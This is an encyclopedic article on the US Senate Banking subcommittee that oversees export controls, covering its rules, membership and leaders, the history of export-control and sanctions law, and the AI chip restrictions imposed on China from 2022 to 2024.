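# The Senate Banking Subcommittee on National Security and International Trade and Finance

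## What the subcommittee covers and who has led it

The Subcommittee on National Security and International Trade and Finance is one of six subcommittees of the US Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Banking Committee). It covers export promotion, export controls, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. The Banking Committee is better known for its work on bank regulation and housing, but part of AI policy falls within the subcommittee's remit because export controls determine which AI chips American companies may sell to China.

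The claim has a formal basis in Senate Rule XXV, which lists export controls among the Banking Committee's subjects, along with monetary policy and the Federal Reserve (Congressional Record, 2025). A Senate committee receives the bills on its subjects, questions the officials who carry out the laws and votes on the president's nominees for many senior posts. A subcommittee is a smaller group of the committee's members who take on part of that work. Under the Banking Committee's own rules, printed in the same source, a subcommittee exists only if a majority of the full committee votes to authorise it.

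### Powers under the committee's rules

Hearings are the ordinary business of a subcommittee, and one senator is enough to take testimony. Witnesses, including government officials, file a written statement 24 hours ahead, speak for up to five minutes and then take questions from each senator in five-minute turns. Senators can send further written questions within seven days, and the witness has 45 days to answer.

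Under the rules for the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027, a subcommittee may hold markups as well as hearings. A markup is a session at which senators amend a bill and vote on it, and the subcommittee's members must get three business days' notice. The subcommittee may then recommend the bill to the full committee if a majority of its members are present and a majority of those voting agree. Only the full committee can report a bill to the Senate.

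Subcommittees can also issue subpoenas if the chair has either a majority vote or the agreement of the ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority party. The full committee has the same power under the same rule. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reported on 3 December that the full committee had authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the chipmaker Nvidia.

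The rules restrict a subcommittee most tightly on investigations, which it cannot start unless the Senate or the full committee has specifically authorised them. The full committee's chair and ranking member can jointly open an investigation by the full committee, but a subcommittee's leaders cannot do the same for a subcommittee investigation. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, since the Congressional Record text does not define an investigation, and a hearing with a reluctant witness and many documents can look a lot like one.

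The full committee handles nominations. It receives the nominee's questionnaire, normally waits at least five days before the confirmation hearing, and votes no sooner than 24 hours after the transcripts arrive. So the subcommittee as a body does not vote on a president's nominee to run the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of chip exports.

Any three members of a subcommittee can ask the chair in writing for a special meeting. If the chair does not call it within three days, a majority of the members can call it themselves. The subcommittee has four Republicans and three Democrats in the present Congress, not counting the full committee's two leaders, so the Democrats can request a meeting but need one Republican to force it.

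### The jurisdiction list

The Senate Banking Committee's list of what this subcommittee covers has nine entries. "Export and foreign trade promotion" means helping American companies find customers abroad. Much of that work falls to the International Trade Administration, a Commerce Department agency that has its own entry. "Export financing" is handled by the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods and insures exporters against non-payment. It also has its own entry. "International financial and development institutions" includes the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which Rule XXV also assigns to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. "International economic policy" is broad enough to cover almost any economic issue that crosses a border.

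The remaining three entries matter most for AI chips: export controls, the "Bureau of Export Administration" and the Defense Production Act. The bureau was renamed BIS in 2002. It writes and enforces the controls on exports of civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and pay for new domestic production.

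The same list includes a Subcommittee on Digital Assets, which does not appear in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Scott Announce Banking and Housing Subcommittee Assignments for the 118th Congress* (2023). Somebody therefore revised the list after February 2023 but left in an agency name two decades out of date. The old name makes no legal difference, because export controls have their own entry.

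Two subjects are missing from the subcommittee's listed jurisdiction. One is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act is the legal basis for those reviews, so a subcommittee responsible for the Act can reasonably treat CFIUS as part of its jurisdiction.

Senators have described sanctions as part of the subcommittee's work, but its stated jurisdiction does not clearly cover them. When Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, became the subcommittee's ranking member in 2021, Pat Toomey, the full committee's senior Republican, described it as "charged with examining matters of trade, sanctions, and national security". Hagerty's press release, *Hagerty Named Ranking Member of National Security and International Trade and Finance* (2021), includes that quotation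 and a statement from Hagerty calling the use of sanctions a priority. Yet its summary of the subcommittee's jurisdiction mentions only international economic policy and export promotion. Sanctions fit best under international economic policy, though only loosely.

Rule XXV does not settle which committee handles sanctions either. Banking's list of subjects does not mention them, while Foreign Relations has general authority over relations with foreign countries. Banking has a claim because most modern sanctions use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which came through the Banking Committee in the Senate, and work largely by restricting what banks may do. In practice, the Senate refers a bill to the committee whose subject predominates in it, so the way a sanctions bill is drafted strongly affects which committee receives it.

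Two bills on Hong Kong show the split between the Foreign Relations and Banking committees. Foreign Relations received the Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act of 2019, which tied the territory's trade privileges to its autonomy and provided for sanctions on officials who abused human rights. The Hong Kong Autonomy Act of 2020 went to Banking because it provided for sanctions on foreign banks that did business with such officials. Its sponsor, Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen, now sits on the subcommittee.

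### Four tools and who oversees them

An American company that wants to sell a rack of AI servers to a data centre in Shanghai must comply with export controls, the rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The company has to classify the server, and it needs a licence for China if the chips inside exceed the performance limits in BIS's regulations. It also has to check the buyer against the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties for whom a licence is required even for goods that others can buy freely. The licence requirement still applies after the server leaves the United States, so a dealer in Malaysia who ships it on to Shanghai needs a licence too.

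The Banking Committee oversees all this in the Senate. On paper the job belongs to the subcommittee, but the full committee has also done it directly. *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Export Controls* (Senate Banking Committee, 2022) announced a full committee hearing whose only witness was Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS.

A Chinese fund that bought an American chip designer would own its designs and employ its engineers, even if nothing left the country at first. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews such deals under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018 extended these reviews to some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, among other deals. A review lasts up to 45 days and an investigation usually up to 45 more.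 CFIUS can demand changes to a deal, but only the president can block it, and he has 15 days to decide. President Trump blocked one in 2017, when Canyon Bridge, a fund backed by Chinese state money, tried to buy the Oregon chip designer Lattice Semiconductor. The Banking Committee oversees this process too, and the subcommittee's claim to a role rests on the listing of the Defense Production Act in its jurisdiction.

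When an American venture fund wants to invest in a Chinese AI start-up, the worry is the opposite one, that American money and expertise will build up a rival. Rules that restrict such investments or require notice of them are called outbound investment screening. An executive order created the programme in August 2023, and the Treasury runs it under a rule that took effect in January 2025. Congress wrote outbound screening into law in December 2025, in the annual defence authorisation act.

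The Treasury rule, as it took effect, forbids investment in a company whose AI system is for military use or took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. For other systems above 10²³ operations, the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury. The fund has to work out for itself which category the start-up falls into, rather than wait for an official to clear the deal as a company before CFIUS does. It faces penalties if it misclassifies the start-up.

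Leaders of the Senate Banking Committee and witnesses discussed outbound screening at a full committee hearing in February 2023, according to *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2023), a summary by SIFMA, the trade association for the American securities industry.

The last case is a bank asked to move money for a blacklisted company. If the company is on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, an American bank has to freeze the funds and report them to the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which is part of the Treasury. The usual legal basis is the 1977 emergency powers act. A foreign bank may not be bound by that requirement, but the United States can threaten it with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms that deal with a party already under US sanctions. The main threat to a bank is losing its accounts at American banks,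 and with them its access to dollars.

The word "blacklisted" can be misleading because export-control and sanctions lists impose different restrictions. In 2019, BIS put the Chinese technology company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricted what suppliers could ship to it but did not, by itself, stop banks from handling its payments. The two kinds of list come from different departments under different laws, and the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations committees divide oversight of sanctions. The full Banking Committee held a hearing on both sanctions and export controls in February 2023. According to the committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2023), the three witnesses were former officials of the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

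### Chairs, ranking members and current membership

The Senate's majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee. Senate rules allow a senator to chair only one subcommittee on each committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. At the Banking Committee, the chair and ranking member have announced the subcommittee rosters together, and the full committee has then approved them.

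Official rosters and a few outside lists identify every chair of the subcommittee since 2009. The 2023 roster and the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Brown and Ranking Member Toomey Announce Banking Subcommittee Assignments* (2021) both list Mark Warner of Virginia and Hagerty as its leaders. The Center for Financial Stability's *Senate Banking Committee Names New Subcommittee Members* lists the leaders for the 116th Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Committee and Subcommittee Assignments for the One Hundred Fifteenth Congress* (2018) lists Ben Sasse of Nebraska as chair and Joe Donnelly of Indiana first among the Democrats, and Aldrich (2018), in *Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee*, identifies Donnelly as ranking member.

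Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* lists the chairs from the 112th Congress onward but not the earlier ranking members, who are marked with dashes below. American Banker's *Senate banking panel finalized with subcommittee assignments* confirms one of its entries, noting that Sasse succeeded Mark Kirk of Illinois, who had lost re-election.

| Congress | Chair | Ranking member |
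|---|---|---|
| 119th (2025–27) | Bill Hagerty (R-Tennessee) | Andy Kim (D-New Jersey) |
| 118th (2023–25) | Mark Warner (D-Virginia) | Bill Hagerty (R-Tennessee) |
| 117th (2021–23) | Mark Warner (D-Virginia) | Bill Hagerty (R-Tennessee) |
| 116th (2019–21) | Ben Sasse (R-Nebraska) | Mark Warner (D-Virginia) |
| 115th (2017–19) | Ben Sasse (R-Nebraska) | Joe Donnelly (D-Indiana) |
| 114th (2015–17) | Mark Kirk (R-Illinois) | – |
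| 113th (2013–15) | Mark Warner (D-Virginia) | – |
| 112th (2011–13) | Mark Warner (D-Virginia) | – |
| 111th (2009–11), as "Security and International Trade and Finance" | Evan Bayh (D-Indiana) | Bob Corker (R-Tennessee) |

The 111th Congress entry comes from the Senate Banking Committee's own roster, where the panel is listed as the Subcommittee on Security and International Trade and Finance. Four years earlier it was the Subcommittee on International Trade and Finance, according to *Senate Banking Committee Announces Subcommittee Assignments For 109th Congress* (2005), a notice from ALTA, the land title insurers' trade association. The notice lists Mike Crapo of Idaho first among the Republicans and Bayh first among the Democrats. The members listed first are normally the chair and ranking member, though the notice gives no titles. The panel had its present name by June 2018, when it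 appeared in the Senate's printed roster.

Warner has chaired the subcommittee in four Congresses and was ranking member in a fifth. Hagerty was the senior Republican for four years before becoming chair in 2025.

PolicySoup's *Subcommittee on National Security and International Trade and Finance*, a roster dated 23 June 2026, lists nine members. The Republicans are Hagerty, Jim Banks of Indiana, Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Tim Scott of South Carolina. The Democrats are Kim, Van Hollen, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. Scott and Warren are members because they are chair and ranking member of the full committee. In the three previous Congresses, the chair and ranking member sat on every subcommittee without a vote. If that is still true, Republicans have a four-to-three voting majority.

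This line-up will change within weeks. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November 2026, and Warren is "poised to take over the Banking panel next year", according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren Gears Up to Take On Wall Street* (2026). A Democrat will also take over as chair of the subcommittee.

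## Export law and sanctions before the chip controls, 1979 to 2018

In 1979 the Banking Committee left export controls to its Subcommittee on International Finance. The subcommittee's chair, Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois, sponsored the bill that became the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the subcommittee held hearings on it. The Act remained the basis of American export law for almost four decades, although it had formally expired for much of that time.

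Congress imposed a near-embargo on the Soviet bloc in 1949 and began to relax it in 1969. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003), a study for the Congressional Research Service, treats the 1979 Act as part of that slow loosening. The Act let the president restrict dual-use exports for reasons of national security, foreign policy or shortages at home. The executive branch chose the goods and the destinations. A foreign policy control lapsed after a year unless the president extended it. An exporter refused a licence could argue "foreign availability", meaning that the buyer could get comparable goods elsewhere in sufficient quantity.

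The Act expired in September 1990, when Congress could not agree on a successor. Apart from short extensions, presidents kept the licensing rules going by declaring a national emergency under the 1977 emergency powers act. Penalties under that act were weaker, with a maximum fine of $50,000 for a company's deliberate violation, compared with $1 million or five times the value of the goods under the 1979 Act. Enforcement agents also lost their police powers and had to become special deputy US marshals. In January 1999 William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the subcommittee there was also a diplomatic reason to act, because the United States was urging Russia, China and others to strengthen their export laws while its own had lapsed.

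### The attempt to replace the Act, 1999 to 2001

Reinsch testified before the subcommittee when it was called the Subcommittee on International Trade and Finance. Its chair was Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, and its ranking member was Tim Johnson, a South Dakota Democrat. The subcommittee held three hearings in 1999, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001), the report that accompanied the later bill. Reinsch appeared at the first, on 20 January. The second, on 16 March, covered agreements among supplier countries, and the third, on 14 April, covered licensing. The full committee, under Phil Gramm of Texas, held four more hearings that June. A footnote in the report lists the last of these, on 24 June, as a subcommittee hearing, but the report's history and the index entry for the Senate Banking Committee's *Review of the Export Control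 Authorities* (1999) both list it as a full committee hearing.

The full committee approved a bill by 20 votes to 0 in September 1999, but the Senate never voted on it. Fergusson (2003) recounts in *The Export Administration Act* that the chairmen of the Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Governmental Affairs and Intelligence committees all placed holds on it. A hold is a senator's notice that he objects to bringing a bill to the floor.

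Enzi tried again in January 2001 with S. 149, and this time the full committee held the hearings from the start. He thanked Gramm for "elevating it to the Full Committee", according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Establishing an Effective, Modern Framework for Export Controls* (2002). He recalled that earlier attempts at reform had failed twelve times.

Gramm described the aim as "a higher wall around a smaller number of items". To make the list smaller, the bill would have lifted national security controls from goods that passed either of two tests. An item passed the foreign availability test if buyers could get it outside the United States, including from allies, at a reasonable price and in quantities large enough to make the American control pointless. The mass-market test depended on whether companies sold the item in large volumes to many buyers through ordinary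 channels, and whether it worked without specialised service. Anyone with an interest could petition the Commerce Department, which had six months to answer. The president could personally override a finding, but an override on foreign availability would expire after 18 months unless he had persuaded the other suppliers to stop selling.

The bill tightened enforcement mostly through penalties. A company that deliberately broke the law would face a fine of $5 million or ten times the value of the export, whichever was greater, and an individual could go to prison for ten years. The bill also authorised money for ten more investigators overseas. A foreign buyer who refused an inspection after delivery would get no further licences for controlled goods until the inspection took place. The bill appealed to exporters because it would speed up licensing. Other departments would have 30 days to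 comment on an application, and any dispute between them had to be settled or sent to the president within 90 days.

Paul Freedenberg, who had worked on the 1979 Act as a member of the committee's minority staff, made the commercial case on behalf of machine-tool makers in February 2001. The government had approved only about half of their licence applications during the 1990s. Yet about 580 of the 718 models of five-axis machines, the most sensitive type, came from outside the United States. Gramm asked whether any refused buyer had had trouble finding a machine elsewhere, and Freedenberg said no. Freedenberg was a lobbyist, but the figures did show that the United States could achieve little by refusing licences on its own.

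The committee approved the bill 19 to 1 in March 2001, after changes that won the Bush administration's support. The one opponent, Richard Shelby of Alabama, argued that the profits from a sale are immediate and easy to count, while the risks are often secret, spread widely and slow to appear. Any procedure that weighs the two equally will therefore tend to favour the sale. Shelby wanted foreign availability to be one consideration among several, and the president to have unqualified power to keep a control in place. The bill did include an "enhanced control" power for serious threats, but the committee wrote that it expected presidents to use it only in extraordinary circumstances.

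Dell, IBM, Intel and other computer makers urged senators to pass the bill in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2001). The Senate passed it on 6 September 2001, by 85 votes to 14. The September 11 attacks five days later are unlikely to have helped a bill that relaxed some controls. But the House was already moving towards tighter controls. On 1 August its International Relations Committee had attached 35 amendments to the House version, including a presumption against licences for some risky exports.

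The House Armed Services Committee went further in March 2002, voting 44 to 6 for a version that would have given the Pentagon much more power. Commerce would have needed the agreement of the Defense and State departments to free an item from controls on either test, and a licence application would have failed if the reviewing departments still disagreed. The Bush administration opposed both House versions, and the Congress ended without a new law. The House had also passed a stopgap extension of the 1979 Act in November 2001, but the Senate did not act on it that year.

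### Computer speed as a limit

The dispute over computers was about how powerful a machine could be before its export required a licence. Manufacturers calculated how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) a machine could perform and compared the result with the limit for the buyer's country. By the late 1990s the Commerce Department had sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in Tier 1, where buyers needed no individual licence, while Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea faced a virtual embargo. The limit mattered most in Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. In 1998 a company could ship a 3,000-MTOPS computer to Tokyo without a licence but needed one to sell it to a military laboratory in Beijing.

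| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Initial US control level |
| February 1994 | 500 | Most destinations |
| 1995 | 2,000 | Tier 3 |
| November 1997 | 2,000 for military use, 7,000 for civilian use | Tier 3, by act of Congress |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

Congress wrote the 1997 limits into the annual defence authorisation act. The president could then raise them only by sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, a long time in the computer business. In March 2000, Harry Reid of Nevada complained that this wait was keeping American products out of foreign markets, according to the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 1999* (2000). Later that year, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

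The security case for controlling exports of fast computers concerned countries that already had nuclear weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that such a country can use data from past explosions to simulate new ones, so it needs fewer tests and other governments are less likely to notice its progress. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official who testified at the subcommittee's March 1999 hearing, later argued that supercomputers could help China build smaller warheads, so that one missile could carry several. Christopher Cox's House select committee had found in 1999 that China was evading the rules on who could use American high-performance computers.

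The argument against the controls was that such computers were already widely available. Home computers with Intel's Pentium III chip were close to the limit by 1999. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the level at which controls had begun. A buyer could also link several permitted machines into a cluster whose combined speed exceeded the limit. Despite the concern about China, Cox told the full committee in June 1999 that a government that could get into the computers at Los Alamos could "probably gain access to a Radio Shack in Europe".

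Clusters were harder to build than this suggests. Andrew Grove, the head of Intel, said that a large team had needed two and a half years to make 9,000 processors work together. Fergusson took this as a sign that the most powerful computing could still be controlled to some degree. In December 2000, *Export Controls*, a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, concluded that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. But it also found President Clinton's reasons for raising the limits that year inadequate, partly because they ignored clusters.

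The industry was right about desktops, since the government had to raise its limit almost a thousandfold in roughly a decade to avoid controlling ordinary office equipment. Controls on the largest systems could still be useful, and the computer makers' representative, Dan Hoydysh, told the full committee that repealing the MTOPS rules would not by itself end controls on computers. But Defense Secretary William Cohen wrote in January 2001 that the Pentagon had searched for a better measure and found no feasible alternative.

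S. 149 would have repealed the 1997 provisions and let the president choose a measure. After it failed, the House rejected a separate repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Commerce changed the formula in April 2006, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, "adjusted peak performance", was expressed in trillions of floating-point operations per second, the arithmetic that scientific computing depends on.

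### Chinese banks and North Korea, May 2017

On 10 May 2017 the subcommittee, by then under its present name and chaired by Ben Sasse, held a hearing on whether the United States should use secondary sanctions against Chinese institutions to pressure North Korea. The Senate Banking Committee's notice, *Secondary Sanctions Against Chinese Institutions* (2017), is headed "Full Committee Hearing", but its text describes a subcommittee meeting.

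It listed two witnesses, both of whom had run financial sanctions for the government. Adam Szubin had been the Treasury's acting head of terrorism and financial crime policy and then acting Treasury secretary. Juan Zarate had been an assistant Treasury secretary and then a deputy national security adviser to President George W. Bush.

China accounted for most of North Korea's trade, so American sanctions on North Korean companies alone could have only a limited effect. Threatening Chinese banks could give the United States more leverage. This had worked in 2005, when the Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, the authorities in Macau froze about $25 million in North Korean funds, and other banks became wary of North Korean business. Doing the same to one of China's largest banks would be much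 riskier, because it could disrupt trade with American companies and lead Beijing to refuse the cooperation Washington was seeking.

The law's move towards secondary sanctions that year began before the hearing. Six days earlier, the House had passed a North Korea sanctions bill by 419 votes to 1. Its main provisions became law in August 2017 as part of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act. One barred American banks from keeping accounts that foreign banks use to serve sanctioned North Koreans. In September, President Trump signed an order allowing the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that knowingly handled significant trade with North Korea.

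Van Hollen and Toomey wanted to make such penalties mandatory. The full committee approved their bill in November 2017, and Congress enacted a version of it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence authorisation act.

### ECRA and FIRRMA, 2018

A debate about foreign investment led Congress in 2018 to replace the export law, which Enzi had tried and failed to do. In November 2017 John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced FIRRMA, the bill to widen CFIUS reviews. He was concerned that Chinese investors were acquiring American technology through minority stakes and joint ventures that CFIUS had no power to examine.

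The full committee, chaired by Mike Crapo of Idaho, handled the bill. It had already held a hearing on CFIUS in September 2017, and it held two more on reform on 18 and 25 January 2018. It approved the bill 25 to 0 in May. ECRA began in the House, where Ed Royce of California and Eliot Engel of New York, the leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in February 2018.

Cornyn's original text of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review some deals in which an American company supplied technology and support to a foreign partner, even if nobody invested in the United States. IBM and other companies objected that export controls should cover such deals. Congress removed the provision and instead used ECRA to order the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export.

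Congress then passed both laws as part of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, whereas S. 149 had needed its own House vote and never got one.

ECRA repealed most of the 1979 Act and gave export controls a permanent legal basis, ending the reliance on emergency powers. It kept the 20-year maximum prison term that already applied under the emergency powers act. For emerging and foundational technologies, BIS had to require a licence at least for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The new law was closer to Shelby's position than to Enzi's, because it had no mass-market exemption and required the government to assess foreign availability without making decontrol automatic.

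Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreign buyer control of an American business. The new law extended reviews to smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gained a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. It also covered some property purchases near military bases. It made filing mandatory for some deals, when almost all filings had been voluntary, and lengthened the initial review from 30 days to 45.

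FIRRMA also counted the emerging and foundational technologies controlled under ECRA as "critical technologies". When BIS adds one to its control list, CFIUS can then review minority investments in American companies that make it.

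## Controls on chips and investment, 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2024 the United States cut off sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and set up a programme to screen American investment there. Export controls were within the subcommittee's remit throughout, but there is no known hearing it held on semiconductors in those years. Its last known hearing before 2025 was on North Korea, in May 2017. It may have held others. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banking and Housing Committee Democrats Year-End Recap and Next-Year Outlook* (2022) counts 22 subcommittee hearings and 89 full committee hearings in the 117th Congress, but does not break the 22 down by subcommittee.

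The main hearings on technology and China took place elsewhere in the Banking Committee.

| Date | Held by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Full committee | Threats from China, including technology, investment and opioids |
| 18 July 2019 | Full committee | How BIS was carrying out ECRA |
| 22 July 2020 | Economic Policy Subcommittee | Economic competition with China |
| 16 December 2020 | Economic Policy Subcommittee | Second hearing on China |
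| 14 July 2022 | Full committee | Oversight of BIS |
| September 2022 | Full committee | Outbound investment |
| 28 February 2023 | Full committee | Sanctions, export controls and other economic tools |
| 31 May 2023 | Full committee | Economic and security policy towards China |
| 18 January 2024 | Full committee | Competition with China in emerging technology |
| 25 July 2024 | Full committee | Export controls, investment security and the Defense Production Act |

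The subcommittee's leaders could take part in all of these because they also sat on the full committee, and because the Economic Policy Subcommittee let all 25 Banking Committee members ask questions at its China hearings.

### Emerging technologies and Huawei, 2019 to 2020

ECRA required the government to control "emerging and foundational technologies" but did not name any. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI, robotics and quantum computing. A long list would have required licences for ordinary commercial software and university research, while a short one might have left out a technology until China already had it. The full committee, under Mike Crapo, took up technology controls in June 2019 and held a hearing on ECRA that July.

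BIS never published a comprehensive list, instead adding technologies a few at a time. Its first new control aimed at AI, in January 2020, covered only certain software for training neural networks to identify objects in satellite and aerial images. In 2022 the agency announced that it would stop distinguishing emerging technologies from foundational ones because sorting them had caused delays.

A few weeks after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, President Trump said American firms could go on selling to it. Chris Van Hollen and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, responded in July with a bill to keep Huawei on the list unless Congress agreed to remove it. The bill did not pass.

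The listing also left Huawei able to design a chip and have a factory in Taiwan make it. BIS closed most of this gap in 2020 by requiring a licence when a foreign factory used American equipment or software to make chips for Huawei. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so the United States could control chips that had never been on its territory.

Two months after the first of those changes, the Economic Policy Subcommittee held its hearing on competition with China. Cotton chaired it and Catherine Cortez Masto was the senior Democrat. Ben Sasse, who then chaired the national security subcommittee, was also a member, according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *U.S.-China* (2021). Cotton argued that China was a more formidable rival than the Soviet Union had been because China's economy was two-thirds the size of America's, while the Soviet economy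 was 40% of the size of America's in 1980.

Martijn Rasser, a former CIA analyst who worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the senators that cutting off Huawei's chip supply and persuading allies to keep the company out of their 5G networks would not be enough. He said the United States needed a broader approach to both 5G and export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Needs New Approach to Semiconductor, 5G Competition With China, Experts Say* (2020). Cortez Masto wanted more public money for research and warned that China would set the technical standards for AI if the United States did not.

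Cotton and Cortez Masto both favoured building up American industry, and so did most of the Senate. The day before the hearing, senators had voted 96 to 4 to add incentives for domestic chip factories to the defence authorisation bill. Mark Warner, then the national security subcommittee's ranking member, and John Cornyn had introduced one of the bills the amendment drew on. Congress did not provide the money until August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act supplied $52.7 billion.

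Cotton's subcommittee held another hearing on China in December 2020, with the Texas congressman Will Hurd among the witnesses (Cotton, 2020, *Opening Statement*). Cotton had promised a report with concrete proposals, and in February 2021 his office published one that called for a partial separation of the American and Chinese economies. So in this Congress Cotton's subcommittee, whose listed jurisdiction did not include export controls, did the work on China that might have been expected of the national security subcommittee.

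### The October 2022 chip rules

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, instead of restricting Chinese companies one by one. It would normally refuse these licences.

The rule defined a chip as advanced, and required a licence for it, only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second limit was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 also reached. This rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and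 slow connections leave chips idle.

BIS also restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. The rule covered factories producing advanced memory chips or logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better. American citizens, residents and companies could not help those factories without a licence, even if they supplied no American goods. Another provision extended the approach BIS had used on Huawei to chips made abroad for Chinese supercomputers.

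Nvidia soon produced the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, so Chinese companies could buy it freely. Computer makers had a similar incentive to design products just below the MTOPS limits of the 1990s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, kept the processing limit, and added a limit based on processing power per unit of chip area to cover smaller chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. These changes stopped sales of the A800 to China, and Nvidia then designed another chip for that market, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

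The rules got little attention from the committee's leaders at first. The Democratic staff's year-end review, dated two months after the rules came out, mentioned semiconductors only in connection with Export-Import Bank loans. It put national security last of four groups of priorities, after cryptocurrency, housing and transport, and consumer protection. At the February 2023 hearing, neither the chairman, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, nor the ranking member, Tim Scott, mentioned the chip rules in his opening remarks, and they spent much more of their time on Russia.

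The two men openly disagreed by July 2024, when the full committee questioned four officials from Commerce, Treasury and the Pentagon. Brown praised the administration for expanding the controls and complained that American companies had helped build up the Chinese military. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export licensing, said the rules were meant to slow China's development of AI for advanced weapons, cyberattacks and military intelligence, according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026).

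Scott was worried about the cost of the Biden administration's chip controls. He cited a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as evidence that they had caused job losses, lower profits and "$130 billion in financial loss across the industry". The New York Fed's economists had measured how far the share prices of affected American suppliers fell around the time of new controls, and the $130 billion was the resulting drop in these companies' combined market value. It reflected investors' expectation that the controls would hurt the companies, not $130 billion in lost sales. Nvidia's market value rose several times over in the two years after October 2022, because demand elsewhere far exceeded what it lost in China.

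Scott's other objection was that China could buy the same equipment from America's allies. This problem, known as foreign availability, had dominated the debates of 1999 to 2001. It was a serious weakness in the chip rules at first because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023, though these did not exactly match the American ones.

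Scott spent more of his opening statement on gun exporters than on chips. Commerce had revoked the exporters' licences, including licences worth more than $71 million held by one small South Carolina firm.

### Russia as a test of export controls

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and nearly 40 other countries restricted sales of semiconductors and other technology to Russia. The restrictions gave senators an early test of whether export controls on chips could work. In June, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said worldwide chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%. Two weeks later, Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified before the full committee. At the hearing, senators from both parties urged Congress to pass its pending chip subsidies, according to SIFMA's *SBC Hearing on Oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security*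 (2022).

In February 2023, Daleep Singh, who had helped design the sanctions on Russia at the White House, told the full Banking Committee that the technology controls were having "profound and underappreciated" effects on Russia's arms industry. He also said that Russia's economy was contracting and faced years of bleak prospects.

Russia's economy grew by more than 3% in 2023, contrary to what Singh had expected. The chip controls raised Russia's costs and forced it to use less reliable suppliers, but it recovered much of its supply through dealers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey. Many of the chips were ordinary commercial products that manufacturers sell by the million. AI processors are easier to track because there are fewer of them and only a few companies make them. Russia's success in obtaining cheap components therefore does not prove that the controls on China would fail, but it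 did show how much the controls depended on enforcement.

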